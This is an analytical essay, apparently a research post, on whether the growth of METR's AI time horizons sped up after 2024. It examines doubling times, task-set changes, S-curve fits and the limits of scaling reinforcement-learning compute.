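| Starting model | Horizon (minutes) | Days to Claude Opus 4.5 | Doublings | Days per doubling |
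|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (14 March 2023) | 3.5 | 986 | 6.51 | 151 |
| GPT-4 (6 November 2023) | 3.6 | 749 | 6.47 | 116 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025) | 60 | 273 | 2.42 | 113 |
| o3 (16 April 2025) | 121 | 222 | 1.40 | 158 |

These are slopes between two points, whereas METR fits a line to all the frontier models in a period, so they exaggerate how much METR's figures would change. But they show where the estimates are sensitive to the choice of model. Changing the start from one version of GPT-4 to the other shortens the doubling time by 35 days, because horizons barely rose between them. Starting at o3 instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out only 51 days earlier, lengthens it by 45 days.

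All four results are below 196 days, which is the best answer to the objection that the speed-up depends on a lucky choice of starting point. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all ten models' horizons gives a doubling time of about 95 days, close to METR's 89 for models from 2024 on. Leaving out any one of the ten gives a doubling time between 88 and 97 days. METR later measured Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out six days before Claude Opus 4.5 and had a horizon of 237 minutes, long enough to count as a frontier model at the time. Adding it lengthens the doubling time to about 100 days.

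So no single model is responsible for the fast average since early 2024. The choice of starting date matters more. The best horizons METR measured stayed at about 4 minutes from March 2023 until spring 2024, so a trend line that starts in early 2024 starts at the end of that flat period, which makes growth look steepest. A line that starts with the first GPT-4 includes the flat period and gives METR's slower doubling time of 131 days.

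An error METR found in March 2026 adds to the doubt about the latest stretch. METR's curve-fitting had included a penalty on steep curves, which METR had meant to be too weak to matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made growth look faster than it was. Removing it cut recent horizons by up to 20%. If Claude Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and o3 lost nothing, the doubling time from o3 onward would rise from 158 days to 205, slightly slower than the long-run trend. The same change would lengthen the doubling time since March 2023 only from 151 to 159 days, and the doubling time fitted to the ten models only from 95 to 98.

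### What the confidence intervals leave out

METR's intervals for single models come from the same resampling of tasks and attempts as the interval for the trend. For Claude Opus 4.5 the original interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. According to METR's January note, 2.5% of the random selections of tasks gave a horizon below the lower figure, and it was unclear whether the model's real horizon was closer to three and a half hours or to six and a half. TH1.1 has more long tasks, which lowered the upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate.

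An error of a factor of two in a time horizon equals one doubling, which is enough to hide a change of pace over a short period. Four-month and seven-month doubling times differ by 1/4 − 1/7, or about 0.11, doublings per month, so the gap takes more than nine months to reach one doubling. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's chart shows a trend over several years but is too noisy to show one over shorter periods. It gives the example of GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which METR's confidence intervals don't clearly separate even though the newer model was obviously more capable.

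However, overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two models differ, because METR gives them the same tasks. Some tasks are much easier or harder for AI than their length suggests, and these tend to be the same tasks for different models. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.73 between models' success rates across tasks. Part of that correlation arises because every model does worse on longer tasks, but a correlation of 0.40 remained after they accounted for length. Much of the error in the models' horizons is therefore shared and cancels out in a comparison.

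Comparing results task by task takes advantage of this. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the original tasks with both the old and the new software. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old software and 6.0 with the new, and each figure was well within the other's interval. A paired comparison across the tasks still showed a statistically significant difference.

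The cancellation is weaker when the models are years apart, because GPT-4's horizon depends mostly on tasks of a few minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's on tasks of several hours. An unusually easy batch of long tasks raises only the newest models' horizons and bends the trend upwards. Something like this happened in the move from TH1 to TH1.1.

Progress over a given period can also be measured by only a few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, most of the progress in 2025 fell between one and four hours, where METR's original set had 14 tasks. Solving one more of them raises the success rate in that range by 7 percentage points. On a typical METR success curve, a 7-point rise near the middle corresponds to a horizon about 40% longer. One task would usually have a smaller effect than this, because METR fits the curve to tasks of all lengths.

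All this resampling keeps the list of models and their release dates fixed. Kwa and colleagues resampled the models separately when they forecast the arrival of one-month horizons. They found that the limited selection of tasks and attempts contributed most of the uncertainty, but that finding covers the whole period since 2019. With six models, resampling the models draws on little data, since a random resample of six contains only four different models on average.

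The scatter of the ten models around their fitted line also gives a rough 95% interval for the doubling time, about 86 to 106 days if the models were independent draws around a straight line. That interval is certainly too narrow, because related models aren't independent, and a list of only record-setters can never show a fall, which makes progress look smoother than it was. Even so, the interval would have to be several times as wide to include 196 days. Chance in release timing is a poor explanation for the pace since early 2024, though it could easily explain the differences between one half-year and the next.

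METR's intervals also leave out uncertainty from choices in the analysis and from errors in the human task times. METR tried several other reasonable success curves, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 35% and changed those of older models less. The intervals are wide enough to contain most of these alternatives, but nearly all of them lower recent horizons, which would make the speed-up smaller.

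### A break chosen after seeing the data

The usual test for a change of slope assumes the researcher picked the date in advance. If the true rate never changed, such a test has a 5% chance of finding a significant change. A researcher who looks at the plot first and picks the most promising date has in effect run many tests. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

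A stricter test also repeats the search for a break. The researcher simulates many records with a constant growth rate and realistic noise, finds the best-looking break in each, and counts how often it is as large as the one in the real data. Ho and colleagues ran a similar check and found that their test detected an acceleration 38% of the time in artificial data that had none. Neither Kwa and colleagues nor METR's 2026 comparison of starting years included such a test.

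Data that arrived after the claim avoid the problem altogether, an advantage that Epoch AI's cross-validation partly shares.

### Moss's reanalysis

A statistical reanalysis by Jonas Moss, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), asked how much METR's results reveal about the shape of the trend. Instead of estimating the horizons first and fitting a line afterwards, as METR does, Moss estimated everything at once, with a method from educational testing that treats the AI models as students and the tasks as exam questions:

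p = σ(a(θ − b)), with b = c + k log t + e

Here θ is the AI model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the human time t at a rate k, and c is a constant. The last term, e, allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty, whereas METR's curve treats them as equally hard. Ability θ follows a curve over release dates. If that curve is a straight line that rises by g a year, horizons double every (k ln 2)/g years.

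Moss fitted four such curves to the TH1.1 results, which go back to 2023, and used each to forecast when AI would reach a horizon of one working month. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, so each has a 95% chance of containing the true date if the assumptions are right.

| Curve for ability | What it means for horizons | Mean date of a one-month horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Constant doubling time | September 2028 | March 2028 – May 2029 |
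| Power law | Doubling time may shrink or grow | January 2028 | May 2027 – January 2029 |
| Quadratic | Doubling time keeps shrinking | November 2027 | March 2027 – October 2028 |
| Saturating | Growth levels off | Almost never | – |

Moss compared the four curves by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their scores differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them. A fifth curve, in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, was uninformative because the results hardly changed the date Moss had assumed beforehand. The data are therefore compatible with steady growth, further acceleration or an approaching plateau.

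This is a strong argument against reading a detailed shape into METR's plot, but a weak one for the old seven-month pace. Moss's straight line has a doubling time of 4.3 months, with an interval of 3.7 to 5.1. Moss warned that this interval is too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exactly known, but it would have to be much wider to include seven months. When the power law was free to bend either way, the fitted curve bent towards acceleration.

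A METR researcher replied that Moss had left out the models from 2019 to 2022, and that some of the curves would probably fit those badly. Moss then added all the available data. The curves still scored within about 3 points of one another, but the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced a visible kink that no single smooth curve fitted well. Moss thought a line with a break around the time of o1 looked like a better fit to METR's original plot, but never fitted one, at first because the older data was missing and later because the calculations took too long. The reanalysis therefore compared four smooth trends but did not test the speed-up itself.

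It does suggest a better version of the sceptical case, in which horizons have doubled about every 130 days since 2023 or a little earlier, with no speed-up in 2024. On this view, GPT-2 and GPT-3 are the wrong standard for normal progress. The flat stretch after GPT-4 is again a problem. At 131 days per doubling, GPT-4's horizon of 3.5 minutes should have grown to about 23 minutes by March 2024, but Claude 3 Opus's horizon that month was only 4 minutes.

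### The date of o3

Thane Ruthenis, a commentator on AI forecasting, objected in spring 2025 that METR's trend depends on somewhat arbitrary dates. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but released it in April 2025. If METR had tested it in December, horizons would have grown 2.25-fold, from about 40 to 90 minutes, in the 98 days after OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September. At that rate the best model in early May 2025 would have had a horizon of about 4.6 hours, and no known model came close. Dating o3 to December instead of April would therefore have made progress by May look far behind schedule rather than far ahead of the trend.

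A METR researcher answered that the trend line uses the dates on which models became publicly available, regardless of when METR tested them. This rule wasn't clear from the original paper, in which Kwa and colleagues defined the release date as the day the developer first publicly announced the model. By that definition o3 belongs in December 2024, although the o3 that OpenAI later released seems to have been a different model from the one it showed that month. The researcher also pointed out that two models are never enough for an extrapolation. A delayed release, a poor match with METR's scaffold or a weak model that briefly holds the record can each shift a data point by a few months, and these shifts average out over many models.

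Ruthenis later withdrew part of the objection after finding that, without GPT-2 and GPT-3, the trend had a doubling time of about 130 days and o3 fell roughly on it.

Moving o3's date to 20 December 2024 hardly changes the average pace since early 2024. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drops out of the list of ten models, because its 60-minute time horizon no longer sets a record, but a line through the remaining nine still has a doubling time of about 95 days. The new date has a much larger effect on the pace after o3, since the doubling time between o3 and Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 158 days to 242.

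The comparison of 2024 with 2025 changes even more. Greenblatt used public release dates, so he counted o3 as a 2025 model. With o3 dated by its announcement in 2024, and with TH1 horizons, the doubling time is 118 days from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to o3 and 415 days from o3 to GPT-5. The fast year is then 2024 rather than 2025, and the part of 2025 up to August is one of the slowest stretches on record.

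## The case for a temporary boost from reasoning training

In an appendix to the original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues considered whether a speed-up in horizon growth might be temporary. They suggested that horizons may have grown faster since 2024 because developers had begun agentic training, in which a model attempts tasks that need many successive actions and receives a reward for the final result. The first round of this training might have given a one-time boost, but they thought it more likely that agentic training would keep growth above its 2019–2024 rate. They reasoned that a given amount of computation might lengthen horizons more in agentic training than in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

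They do not quantify either possibility, but two later arguments for a temporary boost include numbers. One is based on the shape of METR's data and the other on the cost of training.

### One S-curve or two

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, argued that METR's data do not support exponential growth even over short periods. They first fitted a single S-curve to the horizons:

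h(d) = H·σ((d − d₀)/s)

Here d is the release date, H is a ceiling, d₀ is the inflection date and s sets how gradual the curve is. Growth in minutes per month is fastest at the inflection date, when the horizon is half of H, and then slows. The fitted inflection date was 6 June 2025, so by this account the fastest growth was over before the paper was written. On METR's logarithmic plot, the same curve flattens from the start because its doubling time keeps lengthening, reaching twice its initial value by the inflection date.

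Their second model splits ability into two parts:

h(d) = b(d) × r(d)

The base component b represents what a model can do without reasoning training, and the reasoning component r represents what that training adds. Each follows its own S-curve. The estimated inflection date is 21 November 2024 for the base component, ten weeks after OpenAI released o1-preview, and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning component. On this reading, gains from base models began to slow around the time reasoning training arrived, and reasoning supplied most of the gains over the next two years.

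Several S-curves in a row can look like an exponential. Suppose a new training method arrives every 21 months, and each one multiplies horizons by eight over the next 21 months and then adds nothing more. Horizons will double every seven months on average for as long as new methods keep arriving. On a logarithmic plot with a dozen points, this pattern is hard to tell from a straight line. If the next method doesn't arrive, growth stops with little warning. Ge and colleagues prove a general version for a product of evenly spaced S-curves. The product climbs until the last curve reaches its inflection point, and from then on the product stays within a factor of four of its ceiling.

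Such a model can explain the speed-up only if its reasoning component stays at a fixed level for models without reasoning training and then rises sharply. When two components are multiplied, their growth rates add, and the percentage growth rate of an ordinary S-curve only falls. The product of two S-curves that both start near zero therefore has a doubling time that only gets longer, so it cannot produce faster growth from 2024. A reasoning component that starts from a fixed level instead adds a burst of growth that rises, peaks and fades, as a temporary boost requires.

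Ge and colleagues acknowledged that their model levels off because they built it from components that level off, and they wrote that progress will plateau unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Judging whether to expect one requires knowledge of the technology that a curve fit can't provide.

### How well the S-curves hold up

The fit is based on 15 models. Ge and colleagues tested their curves on the same data they used to fit them, which favours curves with more constants, and they listed this as a limitation. They also said substantial work is still needed to validate the assumption that the components multiply.

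Another weakness of the single curve is that it minimises squared errors in minutes, whereas METR's line minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, a 10% error on GPT-5's 138-minute horizon adds more than six times as much to the total error as predicting zero for GPT-4's 5.4-minute horizon. Where the curve bends therefore depends almost entirely on a few models from 2025. The two-component model avoids this problem because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the agents' successes and failures on tasks.

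METR had already argued in its paper that fitting a logistic curve to data like these cannot show when a plateau will come. The early part of any S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so until horizons visibly level off, the data give almost no evidence of when or whether they will. Moss's reanalysis supports this, since a curve that levels off predicted held-out results about as well as the others did. Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves doesn't settle the question either, because none of the eight has a ceiling.

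Later models far exceeded the ceiling implied by the single curve. *tdko's Shortform* lists METR's estimates from around the inflection date as 92 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4. Doubling those gives a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Even the lower end of the interval given in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, 5.3 hours, is above that ceiling. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) uses this missed forecast as its leading example of forecasters declaring a trend over at the moment they happen to be looking at it.

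This evidence is less damaging to the two-component model. Its projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, so a time horizon measured for a model released in February could not favor one over the other. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a time horizon far above both projections. A line that starts at GPT-2's two seconds and doubles every 196 days reaches only about four and a half hours by that February.

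*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also suggests that anyone with no theory of what drives a trend should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Applied to AI progress since 2019, this rule gives a median of seven more years and a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. But the faster trend was only about two years old in early 2026, so the same rule gives it a one-in-three chance of ending within one year and an even chance of ending within two. The boost could therefore be temporary even if the underlying trend lasts much longer.

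### Why cheap gains from reinforcement learning would run out

The other argument is about compute, the computation used to build a model. Reasoning models get their extra ability largely from reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers that can be checked. At first this stage used so little compute compared with pre-training that developers could make it ten times larger at almost no extra cost. They can't keep doing that once it takes up much of the budget.

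Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) set out the argument soon after OpenAI released o3. OpenAI had used about ten times as much compute for o3's reasoning training as for o1's, and released o3 four months after o1. At that pace, reasoning training compute grows a thousandfold a year, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold. Since reasoning training is part of that total, its growth must eventually slow to the fourfold rate.

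The timing depends on how much compute reasoning training used at first, which OpenAI had not published. The most useful comparison was DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with scores similar to o1's. Its reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ operations and cost around $1 million, roughly a fifth of the cost of its pre-training. The largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶ operations, at least 170 times as many. If compute for reasoning training grows a thousandfold a year and compute for the largest training runs grows fourfold, a 170-fold gap closes in about eleven months, in line with Epoch AI's guess of "perhaps within a year". The estimate is rough. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, also comparable to o1, used less than 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, although it had learned partly from DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

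In *How well does RL scale* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, calculated how much total training compute rises each time a developer makes reinforcement learning ten times larger, counting pre-training as one unit. The first and third rows below follow Ord's examples, and the others use the same calculation.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
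|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | From 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| From 0.1 to 1 | From 1.1 to 2 | 1.8-fold |
| From 1 to 10 | From 2 to 11 | 5.5-fold |
| From 10 to 100 | From 11 to 101 | 9.2-fold |

An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the start of the third row. In October 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not quite there but probably close. He wrote that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump beyond GPT-5, and would then be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

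The rising cost matters more because each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improves performance only a little. On the AIME mathematics competition, OpenAI's charts show that a hundredfold increase raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase.

A similar calculation for time horizons supports the same conclusion. Between o1 and o3, horizons in TH1 rose from 39 to 94 minutes, or 1.3 doublings. If the tenfold increase in reinforcement learning produced all of that gain, and the training then grew only fourfold a year, it would produce one doubling about every 16 months. This is much slower than even the old trend, so most of the growth would have to come from other sources.

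Those calculations assume that each unit of reinforcement learning keeps adding the same amount of ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, objects that there is little scaling data and that developers have probably made this training much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks they couldn't do before, even with unlimited thinking time. Ord's evidence comes mostly from one company's charts and a few benchmarks. In the discussion under Ord's essay, one critic expected the next thousandfold increase to bring at least as much benefit as the last, but still expected a slowdown, because companies could no longer just move existing compute over to reinforcement learning and would have to buy more. Both sides therefore agreed that growth in this training had to slow, but disagreed about how much that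 would slow progress.

### A return to seven months

*METR Time Horizons*, the early 2026 post that accepted the speed-up, based a forecast on this argument. It took 3.5 months as the current doubling time. Its best guess was that growth would slow during 2026 and the doubling time would return fully to seven months in 2027, as reinforcement learning grew to a sizeable share of compute. It also allowed that AI tools might speed up research enough to make growth faster.

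Over two years, time horizons would double 6.9 times at 3.5 months per doubling, compared with 3.4 times at seven months. The extra 3.4 doublings would make horizons about ten times as long as they would have been at the old pace. That gain equals two more years of progress at the old pace, and it would remain even if growth slowed again.

METR's measurements match the tenfold figure if the comparison starts in March 2024. At the old pace, horizons would have grown from Claude 3 Opus's 4 minutes to 31 minutes by the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes. But early 2024 was a low point. A trend line that starts at GPT-2 and doubles every 196 days reaches about 210 minutes by the same date, and Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was only about 1.5 times as long. Most of the boost made up for the flat period after GPT-4, and only a small part raised horizons above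 the long-run trend. Someone who thinks the flat period was the anomaly could describe the same data as a recovery.

Why growth should settle at seven months in particular, and not at five or twelve, needs a separate argument. The post relies on Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, who derived a simple relationship:

growth rate of h = c × growth rate of research compute

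If horizons depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and algorithms improve as companies use more compute for experiments, then halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of horizons. Compute had grown three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as horizons on the old trend. Shifting existing compute towards a more productive kind of training would add to the growth of horizons for as long as the shift lasted.

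To support the relationship between training compute and time horizon, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute, though it levelled off slightly at the top. They did not consider this evidence decisive.

However, their result can't show that the speed-up was temporary, because they assumed that horizons grew at one constant rate from 2019 to 2025. If reasoning training permanently increased how much each unit of compute lengthens horizons, as Kwa and colleagues thought plausible, then c rose in 2024. Growth would slow when the shift of compute ended, but the doubling time would stay below seven months.

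### Level shift, slope change and the forecasts for 2026 and 2027

A level shift raises horizons once and leaves the growth rate alone, while a slope change alters the rate itself. In the notation of METR's trend line, with d₀ as the date of the change, they look like this after d₀:

- level shift: log₂ h = a + b·d + L
- slope change: log₂ h = a + b·d + c·(d − d₀)

In the first equation, L is a fixed number of doublings. In the second, c is the extra growth rate, so the gap from the old trend keeps widening. A temporary boost follows the second equation until some date d₁ and the first from then on, with L = c·(d₁ − d₀). Until d₁, nobody can distinguish a temporary boost from a lasting change using horizon data alone, however good the data. That limits what Epoch AI's reasoning split can show, because the split has no term for a slope that later flattens.

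The next table extends each view from November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours in TH1.1. If the boost fades, the doubling time rises evenly from four to seven months over the first year. If there is a single steady trend, horizons return to the trend line that starts with GPT-2 and then double every seven months. That line was at 3.5 hours in November 2025.

| View | Horizon in November 2026 (hours) | Horizon in November 2027 (hours) |
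|---|---|---|
| Lasting four-month doubling | 43 | 341 |
| Boost that fades during 2026 | 27 | 90 |
| Boost that ended in November 2025 | 17 | 57 |
| One steady trend | 12 | 38 |

At the end of the first year, the time horizon predicted by a lasting change is only 1.6 times the one predicted by a fading boost, a gap smaller than the usual error in one of METR's estimates. After two years the ratio is nearly four, so the temporary-boost view is hard to test in 2026 and much easier to test in 2027.

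The explanations also predict different growth rates. If the change is lasting, the doubling time should stay at about four months or less. If recent models were above one steady trend by luck, growth should be slower than the old pace for a while, with a doubling time of about 11 months over the first year, as horizons return to the trend. The doubling time should lengthen to about seven months, with horizons keeping everything they gained, only if the boost was temporary. Ge and colleagues' model is more pessimistic than any row of the table, because growth fades towards zero after mid-2026 unless a new source of growth appears.

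The distinction also affects how soon AI reaches a one-month horizon of 167 hours, which is five doublings above Claude Opus 4.5. AI would get there in July 2027 if each doubling takes four months, but not until October 2028 if each takes seven, even though the boost had already raised the starting point.

Some readers thought the 80% horizons had already returned to the old slope. One comment under *METR Time Horizons* said that they stagnated after GPT-4, rose steeply while developers scaled up reinforcement learning, and returned to the earlier slope after o3, at a higher level. The figures that tdko posted in August 2025 fit this description. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon rose from 92 to 137 minutes, a doubling time of about 200 days, while the best 80% horizon rose only from 20 to 25 minutes, a doubling time of about 350 days. One pair of models with rounded figures is weak evidence.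 But for the newest models, 80% horizons rest on more data than 50% horizons, because they fall at shorter task lengths, where METR has more tasks and more human timings. The two measures had moved together until then, and nobody in the discussion could firmly explain why they diverged. One suggestion was that measurement noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons, which would mean that part of the fast growth after o3 was not real.

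Even if reasoning training runs out of easy gains, growth might not slow, because AI could also speed up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expected AI to take over a substantial part of that research once horizons reached tens of hours, which every view in the table puts in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revises an earlier forecast that progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025. It now expects progress to be a good deal faster, in part because AI has become more useful for AI research. If growth stays fast through 2027, that will count heavily against a plateau. It will be weaker evidence that reasoning training kept delivering gains, since faster research could have made up for lost gains.

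## Whether the test tasks exaggerate the speed-up

A time horizon depends on which tasks METR chose and on METR's estimates of how long each one takes a person. An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. An error can create a false speed-up only if it makes the models of 2023 and early 2024 look weaker than they were, or the models of 2025 look stronger than they were.

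### What the new task set did to single models

The move from TH1 to TH1.1 changed the estimates in this pattern. The table lists the models for which METR published horizons from both task sets. The last column converts each change into doublings, the unit that matters for the trend line's slope.

| Model | Released | Horizon in TH1 (minutes) | Horizon in TH1.1 (minutes) | Change | Change in doublings |
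|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | −0.63 |
| GPT-4 | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | −1.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.10 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.15 |

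TH1.1 gives lower horizons than TH1 for early models and higher ones for late models, which makes the trend line steeper. Between the first GPT-4 and GPT-5, released 877 days apart, horizons doubled 4.7 times in TH1 and 5.9 times in TH1.1. The average doubling time therefore falls from 188 days to 148, even though the models themselves are the same. About half of the difference comes from the lower estimate for GPT-4 and half from the higher one for GPT-5.

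METR described the trend as "somewhat sensitive to task composition". It noted that the new doubling time since 2023 lies inside the old confidence interval, but cautioned that this is only limited reassurance. The interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks in TH1.1 were already in TH1. Replacing all the tasks could have changed the slope more, in either direction.

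METR switched its testing software at the same time, from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework. It compared five models on the original tasks using both programs. With Inspect, o3's horizon fell from 94 to 78 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Only o3 and GPT-4o had significantly different success rates. Both succeeded more often with Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better.

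The software had no consistent effect on the slope. Switching to Inspect shortened the doubling time from 113 days to 102 for the models from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5, but lengthened it from 115 days to 124 for those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. On the new tasks, the two programs gave nearly the same horizons for the three models METR tried, including 116 and 119 minutes for o3. The steeper line in TH1.1 therefore comes mostly from the tasks, plus some random variation between runs.

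### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's success curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Two statisticians at UC Berkeley, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on the results of 26 AI models on the 228 tasks of TH1.1. They started from a version of METR's curve in which all models share one steepness:

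log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β·log₂ t

Here p and t are the same as in METR's curve, α is the model's ability, and β is the amount by which each doubling of human time lowers the log-odds of success. They then replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f is a spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces joined end to end. They required f to rise with human time, so that longer tasks never count as easier, and estimated from the data how fast it rises at each point. All models share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI.

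A second version of their analysis gave each task its own difficulty, which varied around f, and let tasks from one family be unusually hard or easy together. It also accounted for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to agree. If attempts were independent, a model should get the same result on every attempt at a task about 60% of the time. In METR's data this happened 83% of the time, so eight attempts at one task provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

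The fitted curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so half-hour tasks are about as hard for AI models as two-minute ones. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and cover the same distance on METR's plot. If all tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were equally hard, a model slightly too weak for them would have a horizon of about 2 minutes, and a tiny improvement would raise it to 30.

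Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the bend merely fit noise by splitting the 79 task families into five groups and predicting the results in each group from the other four. Both of their versions scored better than the straight-line curve on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new horizons for these models differ substantially from METR's, and some fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new success curves are nearly the same.

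In TH1.1, every frontier model from the first GPT-4 (March 2023, 3.5 minutes) to the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024, 20 minutes) has a horizon within the flat stretch. The first model beyond it was o1 (December 2024, 38 minutes). So the pause after GPT-4 and the first part of the steep rise are both in the range where horizons are hardest to estimate.

The re-estimated horizons differ from METR's mainly in this range. A straight line drawn through a flat stretch of the curve runs too low at the short end and too high at the long end, so it makes a 3-minute task look easier for AI than it is and a 20-minute task look harder. Correcting for this should lower the horizons of models near the bottom of the range, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and raise those of models near the top, such as o1-preview. Horizon growth during 2024 would then look even steeper than on METR's plot, while growth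 past 30 minutes would hardly change.

Much of that extra steepness would come from the flat stretch, not from faster improvement in the models. But this affects METR's published numbers less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaled it to METR's units. The result was almost identical to METR's plot (R² = 0.996), and matched it more closely than their own corrected horizons did. They suggest that METR's method may be measuring ability, even though it reports the results as times. If so, the warning that small gains in ability can produce tenfold gains in horizon applies to correctly estimated horizons, and the rise in METR's figures during 2024 is mostly a real rise in ability on these tasks.

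A rough way to avoid the problem is to compare only models outside the flat stretch. Horizons doubled every 209 days on average from GPT-2 (2 seconds) to o1 (38 minutes), and every 115 days from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5. The 209-day figure depends on a shaky estimate for GPT-2, but METR argued in January 2026 that the slope would be similar whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. Those values would give 175 and 222 days, both well above 115. The comparison rests on three models, and o1 is only just past the flat stretch. Still, it suggests that the shape of the difficulty curve makes it hard to tell when growth sped up and how fast it was during 2024, but doesn't explain away the faster pace after o1.

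Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons grew exponentially ("we do not challenge it here"). Their fits do not use release dates, so the exponential pattern appears only when the horizons are plotted against time.

### Whether ability has a unit

METR's horizons agree with estimated ability, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that ability has no units of a known size, which would make the agreement less reassuring. The Epoch Capabilities Index also shows faster growth from 2024. Supporters of the speed-up count this as separate evidence, but Lewis thinks the two results may share a measurement error.

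The argument rests on the fact that people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day, so the tests change as the models do. Progress could look steady when it was slowing if newer benchmarks spread a small improvement over a wide range of scores, and an acceleration could be hidden if they squeezed a large improvement into a narrow range. The statistical method behind the index can tell these cases apart only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow an S-curve of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. METR assumes the same kind of curve. It also chooses tasks with current models in mind. In its January note, it said that it mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years.

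Lewis raises this as a possibility, but it would take further evidence to show that benchmarks changed in 2024 in the way this explanation requires. If it is correct, it casts more doubt on the claim that *ability* sped up than on the claim that horizons did, because ten hours of human work is ten times one hour anywhere on the scale, provided that the human times are accurate.

### Errors in the human times

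In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, uncertainty in the human times hardly affected doubling times and widened the confidence intervals for individual horizons by only 14%. Random errors in individual tasks largely average out.

The one bias it could not test for was that METR's stronger professionals might have timed the harder tasks. If the people who timed the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who timed the five-minute ones, the eight-hour tasks would take sixteen hours at the slower group's pace. Measured at that pace, the newest models' horizons would roughly double, and recent growth would be faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data that would settle this.

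In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin, a critic of the benchmark, expects the opposite error. The professionals METR timed often worked outside their speciality. Specialists couldn't save much time on very short tasks but might finish long ones much faster, so timing a better sample of people would bring the long times closer to the short ones. Recent growth would then look slower.

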